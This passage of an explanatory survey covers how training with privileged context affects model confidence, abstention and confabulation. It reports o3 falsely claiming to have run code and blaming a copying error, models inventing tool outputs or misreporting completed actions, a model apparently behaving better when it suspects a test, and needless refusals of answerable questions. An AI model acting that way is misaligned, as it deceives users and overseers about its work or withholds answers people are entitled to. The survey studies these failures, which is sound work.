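Self-distillation makes deliberate use of privileged context by running one model in two roles. The teacher receives a problem along with its solution or other help, and the student receives only the problem. In the on-policy version, the student writes an attempt, the teacher assigns probabilities to each next token of that attempt with the solution in view, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. This gives the student feedback on every token, where most reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole answer. (Kaplan and colleagues use the same name for a remedy in which the teacher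 is an earlier copy of the model with no extra information. It cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2.)

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined how a model's writing changes when it can see the solution. They took 100 math problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could solve only some of the time. They used two versions of the solution, a full one that includes the reasoning that led to it and a short one that leaves the reasoning out. They then counted how often the model used ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

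| What the model sees | Share correct | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Problem and short solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Problem and an answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Problem and full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When the model could see the full solution, it used 95% fewer doubt words. Much of that drop came from shorter responses, since the rate per 1,000 tokens fell by only two thirds. Both changes make sense, because a model that can see the solution has less to explore and less to doubt. Imitating these responses is risky for another model that can't see the solution.

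Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view, and another on 800 correct responses written without it. They then tested both copies, without supplying solutions, on AIME and AMC competition problems and on the MATH500 problem set.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Tuned on unguided responses | Tuned on guided responses |
|---|---|---|---|
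| AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

All the training responses were correct, so wrong answers in the data cannot explain the drop in performance. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the loss of expressed doubt, which helps a model notice that it has gone wrong and try something else. But the guided responses averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unguided ones about 12,000, so the model may have done worse because it learned to stop early, regardless of how much doubt it expressed. Either habit would come from imitating responses written with access to the solution.

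When the teacher saw the full solution, on-policy self-distillation also cut the same model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw only the short solution. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, with no privileged teacher, raised the score slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0. In chemistry, however, self-distillation made responses shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that a confident, compressed style works when test problems resemble the training problems, but fails when the model has to work through unfamiliar ones.

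These scores measure problem solving. Writing "wait" in the middle of a calculation is different from telling a user that the answer may be wrong, and a model could explore many possibilities and still give a false answer without expressing any doubt. A test of honesty must look at the confidence the model reports with its final answer.

### Confidence without the teacher's evidence

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, asked models to state their confidence as a number at the end of each response. They argue that self-distillation makes this number too high, because the student learns to report the confidence of a teacher that has seen the solution. They support this with three propositions, which the leave example can illustrate.

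Suppose the correct allowance is five days, but the assistant answers "five" half the time and "ten" the other half. The teacher sees either the current handbook page or an outdated one, with equal probability. The teacher answers "five" 90% of the time with the current page and 10% of the time with the outdated one.

According to the first proposition, the student cannot reproduce the teacher's chance of being right. That chance is 90% or 10% depending on the page, which the student cannot see. The student's best single estimate is the average, 50%, which is also its own success rate. This estimate always differs from the teacher's chance by 40 points, and training cannot remove the error.

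According to the second, the teacher's answers vary less than the student's. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit for an even choice between two answers and 0.47 bits for a 90:10 split. Zhang and colleagues argue that matching the teacher pushes the student to be more certain than its information justifies.

The third concerns how developers choose the teacher's context. They show the teacher only correct solutions, so it is right 90% of the time. A student that copies the teacher's confidence therefore reports 90% confidence, even if it would be right only half the time on its own.

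In practice, self-distillation also teaches the student to solve more problems. If the assistant learns that the answer is five, its success rate rises too, and its 90% confidence may become accurate. So a student becomes more overconfident only if its confidence rises faster than its accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues tested two forms of self-distillation on science questions and on tasks that require software tools. In SDFT the teacher sees an expert's demonstration, and in SDPO it sees feedback or a successful solution. Each cell below gives the percentage before training, after SDFT and after SDPO. The gap is mean confidence minus accuracy.

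| Model and task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0 / 49.1 / 80.6 | 89.7 / 97.2 / 93.5 | 58.7 / 48.1 / 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 64.7 / 67.6 / 66.2 | 97.1 / 99.6 / 97.3 | 32.4 / 32.0 / 31.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, science | 33.8 / 45.2 / 63.0 | 83.1 / 88.2 / 94.9 | 49.3 / 43.0 / 31.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tools | 54.4 / 67.6 / 68.0 | 91.1 / 98.1 / 98.5 | 36.7 / 30.5 / 30.5 |

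Mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons, as the theory predicts. The untuned models were already very overconfident, but accuracy rose by more than confidence, so the gap between the two narrowed in all eight. The paper states that self-distillation widened the gap, but its own figures contradict this. Confidence and the gap should be reported separately because one can rise while the other falls. On science, Qwen3-8B was more confident after SDPO than before training, yet its gap had shrunk from 58.7 points to 12.9.

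Even when the gap narrows, a user may still be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a correct response gets strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one. On the tool tasks, SDFT cut this share from 39.6% to 8.5% for Qwen3-8B, because the model reported nearly 100% confidence almost every time. The share also fell for Olmo on science, but it rose in the other two cases.

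The comparison with reinforcement learning also weakens the claim that privileged context causes poor calibration. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO, a common method that rewards correct final answers and uses no privileged teacher. They measured calibration error by grouping responses by stated confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error was higher after GRPO than after SDPO in three of the four cases, and slightly lower in the fourth. Models trained without a privileged teacher were therefore about as badly calibrated, although a teacher that sees the solution can pass on its confidence.

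### Replacing the teacher's confidence

As a remedy, *The Illusion of Certainty* keeps the teacher's guidance on how to solve a problem but bases confidence on the student's own record.

1. Have the student attempt the problem several times without the privileged context.
2. Check the attempts and calculate the share that are correct.
3. Write that share in place of the confidence number at the end of the student's response, and in the example that the teacher sees.
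4. Continue self-distillation as usual.

If the assistant answers the carry-over question correctly in three of eight attempts, the target confidence is 0.375. The table compares SDFT with and without this change.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 49.1 to 50.0 | 97.2 to 38.2 | 48.1 to −11.8 | 0.486 to 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 67.6 to 70.6 | 99.6 to 69.9 | 32.0 to −0.7 | 0.321 to 0.228 |
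| Olmo 3 7B, science | 45.2 to 44.8 | 88.2 to 52.9 | 43.0 to 8.1 | 0.429 to 0.176 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tools | 67.6 to 72.1 | 98.1 to 89.1 | 30.5 to 17.0 | 0.304 to 0.177 |

Calibration improved in every case, with almost no loss of accuracy. Two reinforcement-learning methods that penalize misplaced confidence reduced accuracy more. On science questions, Qwen3-8B reached 65.8% and 61.6% accuracy with these methods, compared with 80.3% using SDPO with the remedy.

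The improvement is only partial. On the tool tasks, Qwen3-8B's mean confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but only because overconfidence on some responses offset underconfidence on others. Its calibration error was 0.228. On science questions, the model became underconfident overall, possibly because the targets came from attempts made during training, when the model was still improving.

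The better calibration partly carried over to a new subject. After training on tool tasks, models answered chemistry questions with a calibration error of 0.358 with the remedy and 0.599 without it. This suggests that the models learned something about judging their own answers, not just which confidence numbers to write for one kind of task. The result makes the method promising for assistants whose documents are sometimes missing, because the training target reflects how well the model does without help. But all of these tests scored a confidence number, and none checked whether the model would decline to answer or tell the user what information was missing.

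### How a student can become less certain

A later result seems to suggest the opposite. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove that a student trained to match a teacher that sees extra information should be less certain than the teacher, and argue that such training can raise the student's uncertainty.

Their loss differs from the one that Kim and Zhang used. All three studies measure the difference between student and teacher with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. If p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's, the two versions are

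forward KL = Σ q log(q / p)

reverse KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Hossain and colleagues use the forward version and show that the best student then averages the teacher's probabilities over every privileged context that fits what the student can see. Averaging several confident but conflicting distributions produces a less certain one.

The leave example shows that the difference in loss does not explain the disagreement. Suppose the assistant can now also begin with "I'm not sure". The teacher almost never begins that way, because it always has a page to read. Under the reverse version of the loss, the best student's probabilities are the geometric mean of the teacher's, rescaled to add up to 100%.

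| | "Five" | "Ten" | "I'm not sure" | Entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 35% | 35% | 30% | 1.58 |
| Teacher with current page | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.52 |
| Teacher with outdated page | 9% | 90% | 1% | 0.52 |
| Best student, forward KL | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 1.07 |
| Best student, reverse KL | 49.1% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 1.11 |

Both losses produce nearly the same student, which is about twice as uncertain as the teacher but almost never expresses that uncertainty. In less symmetrical cases the two losses can produce quite different students, because the reverse loss makes the student avoid any answer to which one of the teachers assigns very low probability. But neither loss trains the student to express doubt that no teacher expresses.

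The studies therefore seem to disagree mainly because they measure different things. Hossain and colleagues measured the entropy of the next token, Kim and colleagues counted words expressing doubt, and Zhang and colleagues recorded stated confidence. A model can assign similar probabilities to two answers and still state whichever one it picks with full confidence, as Gao's argument implied.

The proof compares the student with its teacher, not with the student before training, so it does not show whether training raises or lowers the student's entropy. In this example, entropy falls from 1.58 bits to about 1.1, but it would have risen if the student had started out sure of "ten". In the experiment, the entropy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 0.70 with ordinary self-distillation and 0.49 with the paper's own method, but the paper's discussion gives no starting value. The actual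 training also capped each token's contribution to the loss, so the proof does not describe it exactly.

Their method, OASIS, reduces the mismatch by choosing which attempts to train on. They cut the student's attempts short and had the model finish them with and without the reference solution. When the original attempt was wrong, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original was right, it did so 99% of the time with the solution and 95% without it. The hidden solution therefore matters mostly where the student failed. Ordinary self-distillation did about 70% of its training on attempts that never reached a correct answer.

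OASIS trains only on attempts that end in the right answer. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score on three math competitions by 3.2 points, compared with 0.1 for ordinary self-distillation. The method resembles the advice that follows from Schulman's argument, which is to train a model on answers it could have reached with its own knowledge. Hossain and colleagues did not test stated confidence or abstention, so OASIS may leave the student no more likely to express doubt than before. An assistant that doesn't express doubt might say "five" one day and "ten" the next. Asking several times would reveal the uncertainty, as it did with Kalai's birthday, but an employee who asks once would have no warning.

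## Models that expect tools, files or images

Supporting context can be a tool's output, which arrives partway through a task, or a file or image that the user attaches. A model trained on thousands of tasks with working tools could learn to expect them, much as the company's assistant could learn to expect the handbook page. When the tool is missing, the model can invent both the fact and the action that supposedly produced it.

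### False claims of running code

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research group Transluce tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 shortly before its release. They gave it no tool for running code, yet it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation, it gave a number and claimed to have checked with Python that it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error.

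Human testers noticed the behavior first. The researchers then had an automated investigator, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hold many more conversations to draw it out. They used software to group the transcripts by type of claim. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop. The researchers also counted 352 instances of a fabricated justification. These counts show that the behavior was easy to produce, but they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the investigator steered the conversations toward it.

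Transluce suggests several possible causes. Rewarding only correct final answers may encourage guessing, and on some training tasks, writing out an imaginary run of code might even help a model reach the right answer. Another possible cause is that the model is missing context about its own work. OpenAI's o-series models lose their earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message, so a model asked how it got a number has no record of what it did and has to produce a plausible story. Transluce also found that o-series models claimed to use a code tool more often than OpenAI's GPT models did, but the two families differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify the cause.

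### Reinforcement learning with and without tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of training experiment that outside testers of o3 could not run. Their test uses 296 tools from an existing safety benchmark. ChatGPT-4o wrote two requests for each tool, and human reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge.

| Condition | Tools supplied | Request | What counts as a failure |
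|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | None | Names the tool to use, such as one that finds a restaurant's address | Inventing the tool or its output |
| Distractor tool | One irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a weather question | Describes the task without naming a tool | Using the irrelevant tool or inventing a better one |

No request can succeed, so the right response is always to say that the needed tool is missing. A language model judges the responses. The requests are worded differently in the two conditions, so a gap between the two failure rates can't be attributed to the distractor alone. Calling a useless calculator is also a milder failure than making up a restaurant's address.

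The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on a set of tool-use tasks. One wrote out its reasoning before acting, and the other called tools directly. The data, reward and other settings were the same. The table also includes two attempts to repair the version that reasons.

| Model | Failures with no tool | Failures with a distractor | Score on tool tasks |
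|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Trained with reasoning, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Trained with reasoning, then with DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training with reasoning roughly doubled the model's score on tool tasks, but it also made the model invent or misuse tools almost every time the right one was missing. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this failure, because its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on a separate tool-use test rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

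Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning, more than reinforcement learning in general, accounts for the increase. Their comparison supports this, but the version without reasoning learned much less. It gained 0.06 on the tool tasks, while the version with reasoning gained 0.23. Some of the difference in failures may therefore reflect how far training had changed each model. Comparing the two versions at equal scores on the tool tasks would help separate these explanations.

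Dependence on tools cannot be the sole cause, because training without tools had a similar effect. The researchers trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As its accuracy improved, its failure rates rose in both conditions. Every GSM8K problem has an answer, so this training, like the tool training, gave the model practice in finishing tasks and none in reporting that a task was impossible. However, the starting model already failed on about a third of the requests with no tool, so the mathematics training may have strengthened a habit that earlier training created.

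The researchers also compared the model's internal states before and after the mathematics training. The states changed little on mathematics problems and much more on requests that needed a missing tool. A simple classifier using the late layers distinguished correct responses from invented ones about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results show where the changes appear, but not why the model invents tools.

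Two further comparisons involve reasoning without new reinforcement learning. One compares ordinary instruction-tuned models with models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its reasoning. The other uses Qwen3 models whose written reasoning a user can switch on or off.

| Comparison | Failures with no tool | Failures with a distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned to distilled | 34.8% to 74.3% | 54.7% to 78.7% |
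| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned to distilled | 62.5% to 96.3% | 99.7% to 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off to on | 4.1% to 5.4% | 36.2% to 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off to on | 5.1% to 8.8% | 46.6% to 50.7% |

The distilled models are weak evidence because DeepSeek did not build them from the instruction-tuned models in the table. It built the Qwen version from a mathematics model that may never have learned to handle tool requests. The Qwen3 comparison is better controlled because the weights stay the same, but most of its differences are small. For example, with 296 requests per condition, the rise from 4.1% to 5.4% is four extra failures. Only the 8-billion-parameter model's rise with a distractor is large, at about 61 extra failures.

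The Qwen3 models also failed far less often than Qwen 2.5 when they had no tools at all, even with reasoning on. A model can therefore reason well and still be honest about missing tools, at least in this simpler condition.

In a 2025 preprint, Yin and colleagues describe a causal relationship between reasoning and invented tools, while in the published version they more often call it an association. The causal claim seems fair in a narrow sense for the reinforcement-learning runs, because the researchers trained one model and its failures rose. It is less certain which part of the training caused the increase.

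### The cost of the remedies

The prompt's warning to use only the tools provided made little difference. DPO worked better. When the tool was missing, the preferred response in each training pair said so, and the rejected one invented the tool's output. When the tool was available, the preferred response used it and the rejected one refused. These latter pairs were meant to keep the model from becoming passive.

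With DPO, the model lost about half of what it had gained on tool tasks. It scored 0.34 on them and failed on 55.8% of requests with no tool and 71.4% of those with a distractor. A model exactly halfway between the untrained and trained versions would score 0.335 and fail on 62.5% and 77.4%, so DPO was only slightly better than undoing half the training. The failure rates are still well above those of the untrained model.

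Yin and colleagues tested one prompt and one round of DPO on a single 7-billion-parameter model, which is too little evidence for their claim that reducing invented tool use unavoidably makes a model less useful. They did not try rewarding honest admissions during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had already done with GPT-5.

### Missing images and broken tools

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on the model's safety tests, describes training on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible. OpenAI removed important content from some requests, such as the image a question was about. In other tasks, it disabled tools or made them return error codes. It rewarded the model for admitting it could not do what the user asked.

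The tests resembled this training. In one, OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. In another, the questions required web browsing but the browsing tool was broken, and in a third, the coding tasks were impossible to complete. The table gives the percentage of deceptive responses from o3 and the reasoning versions of three later models. Its last two columns come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2.

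| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict answer format | 87 (one version of the test) | 9 (one version of the test) | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Missing image, lenient answer format | – | – | 34.1 | 54.0 |
| Broken browsing tool | 61 | 11 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Impossible coding task | 47 | 17 | 17.6 | 25.6 |

The o3 figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the drop from o3 to GPT-5 suggests that training on missing inputs can greatly reduce confabulation. This isn't proof, because the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5 improved much less on AbstentionBench, an outside test of questions that are underspecified or impossible to answer, where it correctly declined 53% of them, compared with 44% for o3. It may have learned to recognize the particular gaps in its training data better than missing information in general.

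The improvement on missing images did not last. GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% of questions about absent charts when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer. OpenAI says the model prioritized following the format over abstaining. That explains only part of the problem, since the rate also rose by about 20 points in the lenient version. The strict format had not caused the same difficulty for GPT-5.1, which did equally well in both versions.

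The same conflict could arise in the leave example if payroll software requests the number of carry-over days from the assistant and accepts only an integer. The assistant could not both follow the format and report that the handbook page is missing.

An overall measure would not have shown this setback. In samples of real traffic, OpenAI's monitors flagged deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. The deception rate with broken browsing also stayed almost the same, while the rate with missing images rose sharply. This may be because the browsing tool returned an error message, whereas nothing in the input indicated that an image was missing. The tests by Sethi and colleagues fit this explanation, since explicit errors led to no dishonest responses and blacked-out values led to many. OpenAI did not test it, which would require asking the same chart questions with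 and without an error message.

A model can also fail to notice that the user has left something out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations and was worse at asking when information might be missing. Yet its score on one version of the health benchmark rose from 94.5% to 96.6%.

More recent results with a missing search tool are much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simple test in which the model gets a task that would normally need search, but has no search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra failed to mention in its final message that search was unavailable 1.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With simulated time limits from four minutes to a year, Astra's failure rate was 2.5% to 3.3%. The smaller GPT-6 Luna improved less,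 with a failure rate about a third of its predecessor's.

The size of Astra's improvement depends on the version of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol fails ten times as often as Astra in the main part of the card, and almost fifty times as often in a later appendix. OpenAI slightly updated the test between the two results. It also ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception, so both models may do better in ordinary use.

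This test measures whether the model admits that search is unavailable, not whether it makes up an answer. A model fails if it answers correctly from memory without mentioning the missing tool, but would pass if it mentioned the missing tool and then guessed. The 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore not a confabulation rate and can't be compared with the 9.1% for GPT-5.2 in the browsing test.

A second test in the card is closer to the o3 case, because it counts false reports about completed actions and tool access in coding tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading reports four times as often as Astra. OpenAI does not identify which part of Astra's training produced either improvement. Astra also showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its honesty in tests may somewhat overstate its honesty elsewhere.

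Anthropic tests how its models respond to missing files as well as missing tools. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for work that needs tools the model does not have, such as running code or querying a database. The other refers to absent attachments or contains unfilled placeholders. On one of the sets, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but this result covers hallucination in general and does not isolate missing tools or files.

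The results from OpenAI and Anthropic show that the problem persists in some 2026 models and that newer models are not always better at reporting that something is missing. They do not show which company's models are more honest, because the prompts and the definitions of failure differ.

### Error rates with browsing on and off

OpenAI tested GPT-5 and o3 with and without web browsing on three sets of prompts asking for biographies or for detailed answers about people, places and concepts. The company had o3 list the claims in each response and check them online. With or without browsing, GPT-5's reasoning model made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3.

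GPT-5 improved at answering without browsing even though OpenAI had also trained it to browse well. But OpenAI had separately trained it to make fewer errors when answering from memory, because many developers use its models without browsing. The result shows that a model can learn both, but not whether training with browsing helped or harmed its answers from memory.

*GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that cites Mashable's report on OpenAI's figures, gives average hallucination rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2's rate was lower with browsing on, and OpenAI reports that it fell below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. Those areas cover only some of what users ask about, so subtracting 1% from 10.9% would not reliably estimate how much browsing helps.

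Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure only the value of browsing. Suppose an assistant trained with browsing makes errors in 5% of its claims when it can browse and 11% when it cannot. Browsing then prevents six errors in every hundred claims, but that gap doesn't show whether training with browsing made the assistant better or worse at answering alone. To find out, a developer would need to train a second copy in the same way but without browsing, then test both copies with browsing off. If the second copy made errors in 8% of its claims, training with browsing would have made the first one worse at answering alone, and if it made errors in 14%, better.

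A comparison of two models with browsing on has a similar limit. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* found errors in 4.5% of claims from GPT-5's reasoning model and 12.7% of claims from o3. GPT-5 did not achieve this by saying much less, since its responses averaged 7.2 correct claims and o3's averaged 7.7. But its lower error rate could come from better searching, reading or recall.

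An error rate also does not show whether a model abstains when it cannot browse. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, shows this more clearly because the model can decline to answer. The table uses OpenAI's results without web access, and the questions counted as neither correct nor wrong are those the model did not answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
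| GPT-5, reasoning version | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5, small reasoning version | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The small GPT-5 model and o4-mini answered about the same number of questions correctly, but o4-mini guessed on almost all the rest, while the GPT-5 model declined to answer more than half the questions. OpenAI had trained both generations to use web search, so that training does not by itself determine whether a model guesses when it cannot search.

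## Training and testing an assistant whose retrieval can fail

A company that trains its own assistant decides how many of its training examples include the handbook page. Lee and colleagues tested this choice on Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the number of training examples fixed and included passages in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. As the share rose, the model generally answered better with passages and slightly worse without them. They found the best balance at 50%, though they show these scores only in a plot, without exact numbers.

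They also tried routing, which sent questions with a passage to the context-trained copy of the model and all others to the context-free copy. Routing averaged 56.7 over nine datasets, each tested with and without passages, while a single mixed model averaged 55.6. Extra training may explain part of the lead, because each copy had trained on twice as many of its type of example as the 50% mix.

In the LoRA version of the experiment, which needs less compute, a model trained on the combined data scored 53.0, below the 54.5 for routing and almost the same as the 52.9 for training with context throughout. The averages for this version are not fully consistent.

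The router checks only whether a passage is present. If search returns nothing, the leave question goes to the copy that is better at recall, but if search wrongly returns the page on sick leave, it goes to the copy that was trained only with relevant passages and so never learned to disregard irrelevant ones. Lee and colleagues assumed that supplied context is relevant and reliable, so the score of 56.7 doesn't reflect errors of this kind. They suggest training a router to assess whether the context would help.

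A mixed model could instead receive a signal in its input, like the indicator token that marks context-dependent instructions. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* notes that the model may also learn to associate such a token with unrelated stylistic patterns in the examples that carry it.

### Varying how useful the context is

The company chooses how relevant the context is as well as what share of examples include it. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied relevance using worked examples instead of documents. They fine-tuned four models to translate English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi or German, with up to five example translations in each input. They trained one version of each model with random examples, another with the most similar examples found by a word-matching search, and another with a mixture.

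Training on random sentences taught the models to ignore their context. When given a closely related example at test time, they gained little and did worse than models trained without any examples. Training on similar sentences usually made the models weaker when the test examples were unrelated, and somewhat more likely to copy. In one test, a Qwen model was asked to translate "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" into Lithuanian, but copied the translation of an unrelated example, which said that each tablet contains 121.3 mg of lactose. A reader who doesn't know Lithuanian would have no reason to suspect the error. The version trained on the mixture translated the sentence it was given.

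In the training mixture, half the inputs had only random sentences, a quarter had only similar ones, and a quarter had one similar sentence among random ones. The mixture also included a few near-duplicates of the sentence to be translated, together with the correct translation. Models trained this way were competitive or better at every level of similarity.

A further test closely resembles the company's practice of always supplying the right page. When the researchers made a near-duplicate available for every training sentence and always chose the most similar examples, the model did well when given closely related examples but much worse when given unrelated ones. The exact training mixture matters less, since without near-duplicates, combining random inputs with similar ones worked as well as the full mixture.

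None of these tests required abstention, and a worked translation differs from a page that states a fact. Still, the result agrees with the experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues, in which training on half-relevant documents preserved most of the benefit. The company could train the model with the right page for some leave questions, an irrelevant page for others and no page for the rest, and make abstention the target wherever the model lacks the information to answer.

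### A break-even rule

Whether training with context pays off depends on how often search fails. Suppose it raises accuracy by g points on questions that arrive with a useful page and lowers it by l points on questions that arrive without one. If a share q of questions arrives without a page, overall accuracy changes by

(1 − q) · g − q · l

which is positive as long as

q < g / (g + l)

Uzunoglu and colleagues' results for Qwen3-14B illustrate the rule. The table compares two kinds of context-augmented training with training on the same questions without documents.

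| Training documents | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with supporting documents | g | l | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 86.6 | – | – | – |
| 8 of 8 relevant | 58.4 | 89.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 36% |
| 4 of 8 relevant | 62.3 | 89.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 64% |

If search returned nothing for one question in five, the three models would score 82.1, 83.5 and 84.3 overall. A router that always chose correctly between the first two would score 84.7, only 0.4 points more than the third model, which was trained on half-relevant documents. For a company in this situation, better training data would bring most of the benefit of a second model.

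The break-even share varies a lot. With eight relevant documents, it is 45% for the law questions and 63% for the health questions. Across the five model sizes, it ranges from 36% to 78%. These estimates are also imprecise. The 36% is based on a gain of 3.2 points, which is only about 20 questions in a test of roughly 600. If the true gain were 1.5 points, the share would be 21%.

Misleading pages lower the limit further. With documents written to support a wrong answer, Qwen3-14B scored 43.4 after training without documents and 28.5 after training on eight relevant ones. Even if search always returned documents, context training would stop improving the overall score once 18% of questions came with such misleading documents. Training on half-relevant documents raises that limit only to about 20%. Most wrong pages in a company's files are probably less persuasive than eight sentences written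 to mislead, so the real limit may be higher.

### Adding a penalty for confident errors

A company can penalize errors with the scoring rule in *Trust or Abstain?* (2026), which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The competition in *Honest AI* scores answers the same way.

This penalty does not change the break-even share if the models never abstain. Each correct answer lost then becomes a wrong answer, so g and l both double and their ratio stays the same. The penalty matters when one model abstains more than the other. Uzunoglu and colleagues do not report abstentions, so the table below combines their accuracy figures with invented abstention figures. It compares two versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained without documents and one trained with eight relevant documents, and assumes that both answer every question when documents are present.

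| Who abstains when documents are missing | Context-free: correct / wrong / abstained | Context-trained: correct / wrong / abstained | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.1 / 35.9 / 0 | 58.4 / 41.6 / 0 | 36% |
| Only the context-free model | 64.1 / 15.9 / 20 | 58.4 / 41.6 / 0 | 17% |
| Only the context-trained model | 64.1 / 35.9 / 0 | 58.4 / 21.6 / 20 | None, context-trained always ahead |

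If a quarter of all questions arrive without documents, the context-trained model leads by about 1 point in every row on accuracy alone. With the penalty, it trails by about 3 points in the second row, but in the third row it leads no matter how often search fails.

### A release test

To get real abstention figures, the company can run a test before releasing the assistant.

1. Choose questions that the model reliably answered without documents before training, such as which days are public holidays, and an equal number that it cannot know, such as invented leave rules.
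2. Ask each question with the right page, with no page, with an irrelevant page and with conflicting information.
3. Record the shares of correct, wrong and abstaining responses separately for each combination.
4. Repeat the test on every candidate model, using the instructions that the finished product will use.

The company needs to choose the known questions before training. If it chose them afterwards, the test would leave out any fact that training had made the model forget.

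| Context | Fact the model knew before training | Fact the model cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Right page | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| No page | Correct answer from memory, if policy allows it | Abstention |
| Irrelevant page | Correct answer from memory, if policy allows it | Abstention |
| Conflicting information | A warning that the page looks wrong | A warning that two supplied pages disagree |

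The middle column shows needless refusals. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports on a model that answered 83.7% of its test questions correctly without documents. When it received three true but off-topic passages and an instruction to answer only from the context, it abstained in all 147 runs. For example, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without documents when asked which team Kaepernick played for, but "Not enough information" with retrieved documents. This model would have received a perfect score on a test that included only unanswerable questions. The closed-book test had to use a different instruction, so the refusals may come from the wording rather than training. The company could check by repeating the test with an instruction that permits answers from memory.

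The "irrelevant" pages also need checking, because they may contain the answer. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) examined the common shortcut of treating a question as unanswerable whenever search misses the documents that the benchmark marks as relevant. Among contexts without a marked document, 28% still contained the answer with the weakest search system tested, and 72% did with the strongest. Qwen3-4B answered 62% to 67% of questions correctly when given the contexts that contained the answer, but only 1% without documents, so it was reading the answers rather than recalling them. The shortcut would count those correct answers as failures to abstain. It also made a search score that ignores the documents' content look like the best way to detect a missing answer, which could lead a company to build the wrong router.

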